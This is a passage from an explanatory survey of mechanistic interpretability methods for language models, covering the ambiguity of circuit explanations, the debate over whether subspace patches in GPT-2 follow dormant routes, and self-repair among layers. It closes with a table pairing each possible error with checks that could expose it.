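Other researchers build fact-storing MLPs whose workings they know from the start. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) placed one inside a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task, then replaced it with another that stored different facts. If the transformer recalls facts from its MLP and not from its attention weights, its answers should change to match the new facts. They did so under several restrictions, including removing the residual connections that ordinary language models rely on. *MLPs are Hebbians*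 (2026) gives an improved construction in which the number of stored facts grows with the number of parameters as fast as information theory allows.

A formula specifies how these networks store any set of facts, so a table of facts can have an understandable mechanism. This doesn't show that training produces the same mechanism in Pythia or any other language model.

### Several explanations for one network

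Even if a rule reproduced the lookup perfectly, a different rule might do so too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often this happens in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

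The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then found 45,543 consistent ways to read these circuits' neurons as logic gates, or about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Patching experiments of this kind therefore couldn't determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs.

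The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations but did not remove the ambiguity.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs apart from added noise. An explanation of a language model has to fit many more inputs, which should rule out more alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

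Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any account that lets them do so reliably, even if others work equally well. But anyone who claims that a model computes an answer in one particular way needs evidence against the alternatives. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

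## Patches that succeed by an unusual route

A patch can switch a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. The risk is greatest when an experimenter patches only one direction within a state and uses an optimiser to find one that works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens and found such directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Knocking out a component can mislead in the opposite way, by making the component look unimportant when other components compensate for its loss.

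### A patch along one direction

Patching along one direction leaves the rest of the state unchanged. With v for the direction, a vector of length 1, the patched state is

h(patched) = h(original) + ((h(donor) − h(original)) · v) v

The dot product measures how far apart the two states are along v, and the patch moves the original state by that distance.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies a number from its input to its output. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

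output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first value does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0. Only the third value carries the number through the network. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
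| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to both the first and the second value. The second value counts double, so the output rises by 4 and matches the donor's. But the third value, which normally carries the number, is still 1, and the second value, which is always 0 in an ordinary run, is now 2.

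A patch needs a direction that differs between the two inputs and can affect the output. The first value differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second can affect the output but is the same for both inputs. A mixture of the two meets both conditions, although neither value normally helps to copy the number.

### The same problem in a language model

MLP layers allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the layer's output, though prompts can still differ along them.

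Makelov and colleagues tested this on the name-completion task, with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The donor prompt swaps the first two names. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name-mover heads. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

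| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole state works about as well. The MLP direction fails both comparisons. Simple overfitting does not explain this, because the test used names and sentence templates that were not in the training data.

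Makelov and colleagues also gave the MLP random weights and trained another direction on its hidden values. Adding the resulting change to the real layer's output lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did. The effect therefore seems to depend on the layer's position between two communicating groups of heads rather than on what it has learned.

### Switching a recalled fact

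For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations, from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. A typical pair has the original prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the donor prompt "The Colosseum is in". They patched the hidden values of one MLP layer at the last subject token. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction that makes the model prefer the donor's answer, here "Rome".

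One experiment compared three patches layer by layer. Patching along the learned direction often switched the answer. Removing the part of the direction that can't reach the layer's output eliminated this effect. Patching all the layer's hidden values had a negligible effect on the logit difference between the two answers.

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also compared the learned directions with the actual difference between the two subjects' hidden states. This difference had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part of the direction that can't affect the output and about 0.4 with the other part, so the two subjects differed mainly along the first part, as in the small network.

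The comparison shows that the learned direction has a much larger effect than the layer's normal response to the donor prompt. The layer may still play a part in recall, even though the whole-layer patch failed. Restoring single MLP outputs generally had negligible effects in the 2022 traces too.

### How such a patch becomes an edit

The same mathematics helps explain why ROME can edit facts in layers that may not store them. A rank-one edit adds a matrix abᵀ to the layer's output weights W, which changes its output for a hidden state u by (b · u)a. Makelov and colleagues show that the following choice reproduces a patch from a donor state u(donor) into an original state u:

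a = ((u(donor) − u) · v) Wv, with b chosen so that b · u = 1

At the patched token, the edit and the patch then give the same layer output. The edit also applies to every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions. So if patching along any direction switches a fact by an unusual route, the corresponding edit does too.

They also started from ROME edits and looked for similar interventions on a single direction. Ordinary patches were too weak, so they allowed v to be longer than 1 and replaced the donor state with zeros. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the modified patches closely matched the ROME edits. When they removed the ignored part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

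Those layers are above the early site found by causal tracing, so this could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed far from a fact's tracing peak. An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a normally inactive route is not a fault in the edit.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

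They first argue that removing the ignored part can also make a legitimate direction fail. In the small network, the third value carries the number, so (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. But the output also stays the same if the second value falls by 1 while the third rises by 2. So (0, 0, 1) has an ignored part too, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch has only 20% of its original effect.

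The result depends on whether one rescales the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code. In the example, rescaling makes the loss smaller, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss larger.

| Direction | Output, full direction | Output, remainder | Output, rescaled remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third value | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixture of first and second | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

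The supposedly legitimate direction looks worse than the misleading one without rescaling, but both pass once rescaling is applied. The network has only one output number, so all directions that affect it point the same way once the part that the output ignores is removed. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2 small's MLP layers, which have 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small network, because describing the hidden layer with different axes can make the two directions swap roles.

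Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that the directions in which a network's hidden state varies on ordinary inputs can have a component that later weights ignore. Such a component is therefore not in itself a sign that the explanation is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also object to the factual experiment, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. They find the seemingly perfect success rates unsurprising, since such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer. A direction that represents something the model uses should also work for facts it was not trained on.

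The disagreement over the name task is about which measure to use. Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that lowering the probability of one of two names from 50.5% to 50.25% is enough to halve the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several heads normally share this signal, so an effect this large from a single component is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

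Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper. That version suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Neither side thinks a direction fitted to one pair of facts explains recall well. They still disagree about what a successful patch shows when its direction does generalise. The layer may contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch may change only one of them. Wu and colleagues would count this as a discovery about the network's causal structure.

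Makelov and colleagues think it more likely that the MLP layer is not involved than that its signals cancel. They expect such a direction to exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and it seems implausible that all these layers contain signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their argument, but the argument assumes that heads and MLP layers are the right units for an explanation.

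This problem affects causal tracing less, because causal tracing restores whole states or outputs and doesn't involve searching for a direction that produces the desired answer. The dispute matters most for claims that a particular direction represents a fact.

### Components that others compensate for

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how whole layers compensate for one another in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly, and measured each layer in two ways at the last token of the prompt.

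The first measure is the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. The second is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with outputs from 15 other prompts, one at a time. For most prompts and layers, the second measure was smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, because a replacement removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

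In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. Many later MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the replacement. These numbers are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Intact run | Layer 18 replaced |
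|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Later MLP layers | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Layer 18 contributes 4.0 directly, but replacing it lowers the total by only 1.5, because layer 20 makes up 1.5 of the difference and the MLP layers make up the other 1.0. An experimenter who measured only the total would think layer 18 less than half as important as its direct contribution suggests.

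The total shows how much the model would lose without layer 18, and the direct contribution shows how much layer 18 normally adds, so neither is the correct measure in general. McGrath and colleagues also found that compensation was partial on average, so replacing a layer still reduced the model's support for its answer. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain these backups.

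These experiments concern the end of the prompt, so they do not show whether MLP layers at the last subject token have similar backups. A small knockout effect there would leave that possibility open.

Later papers, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), also study this behaviour. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect that occurs without a knockout. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that if the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

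The second layer also adjusts the strength of its correction when an experimenter changes the first layer's contribution. Removing the first layer therefore removes some of the correction too, so the net loss is smaller than that layer's own contribution even if no backup becomes more active. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues did not study factual patching, but their result is a reason not to assume that a knockout effect of a given size means the same thing in GPT-2 XL as in a newer Llama or Qwen model.

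### Heads that fail to carry a computation elsewhere

A component can pass several common tests and still not carry the information attributed to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. He asked four questions about them:

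- Does knocking out the head damage one kind of task more than the others?
- Can a simple classifier read the task or operation from the head's output?
- Does restoring the head's clean output in the same prompt repair the damage?
- Does moving the output into a matched prompt make the model perform the donor prompt's computation?

Restoring a head's clean output at every position would just undo the knockout, so the third test is useful only for showing where restoration works. In Qwen's clock-time task, restoring head L0H0 at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore matters while the model processes the question.

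Quirke then patched L0H0's output from questions that add hours into questions that subtract them. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, but a donor that asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt raised the log-probability of its answer by 1.338. The probabilities of unrelated answers rose too. The patch evidently transferred something general about the donor prompt rather than an instruction to add.

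The same-answer control tests whether the patch carries the answer instead of the operation. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for 6 − 3 and the donor asks for 6 + 3. After the patch, "9" becomes more likely, either because the model now adds or because the donor's state already contains "9". The control replaces the donor with a question such as 3 × 3, which has the same answer but doesn't involve addition. If the probability of "9" rises by a similar amount, the original result is no evidence that the patch transferred addition.

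This control mattered for a group of directions in another Qwen head, L14H15, which seemed to carry information about comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". Adding the signal raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, but same-answer donors could have comparable effects. The intervention changed no answers, even on prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

The table shows results for five heads whose knockout damage Quirke could repair at the prompt's tokens.

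| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the tested heads cleanly transferred a computation, but they may carry information about one. The receiving prompt still specifies a different operation, and other components may outweigh the patched head. Quirke checked the method by adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream. The vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 on prompts that did not specify the task, but had no effect on prompts that contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

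In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation, raising success from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best control. It worked in only one of three training runs because the other two models did not form a strong signal of this kind. Neither check establishes that the method would detect an instruction carried by a single head in a large model.

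Variengien and Winsor transferred requests between prompts by replacing the whole residual-stream state, while Quirke replaced only one head or a small group of heads, so the two results are compatible.

Quirke's study used facts only as a comparison task. The knockout screen found heads that selectively affected capital-city questions in Llama and Mistral, but the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, none of them factual. The study therefore doesn't overturn any particular claim about fact-recalling heads, though it shows that the first three kinds of evidence can all be present without the fourth.

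### Checks for each error

The table matches each mistaken conclusion with experiments that could expose it.

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| A learned direction uses a route that is normally inactive | Patch the whole state, remove the ignored part of the direction, and test whether ordinary prompts vary along the rest |
| The direction fits only the facts used to train it | Train it on many facts and test it on others |
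| A component looks unimportant because others compensate | Compare its direct contribution with the total loss, and knock out suspected backups together |
| A patch carries the donor's answer instead of its computation | Use a donor with the same answer but a different computation |
| A patch carries general context from the donor prompt | Use a donor that asks for the same computation as the receiving prompt |
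| A transfer test fails because it isn't sensitive enough | Try to transfer a state known to carry the computation, using the same kind of component and prompt |

Removing the ignored part is easiest in an MLP layer, where the output weights determine exactly what that part is. Makelov and colleagues found no part of GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, so they had to use the 192 dimensions that the three name-mover heads read instead. They could do this only because earlier work had identified those heads.

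Knocking out suspected backups together can also show what they replace. When layer 20 contributes more after layer 18 is knocked out, it may only be adding support for the final answer, or it may also be supplying information that later layers need. McGrath and colleagues note that single knockouts can't distinguish these cases.
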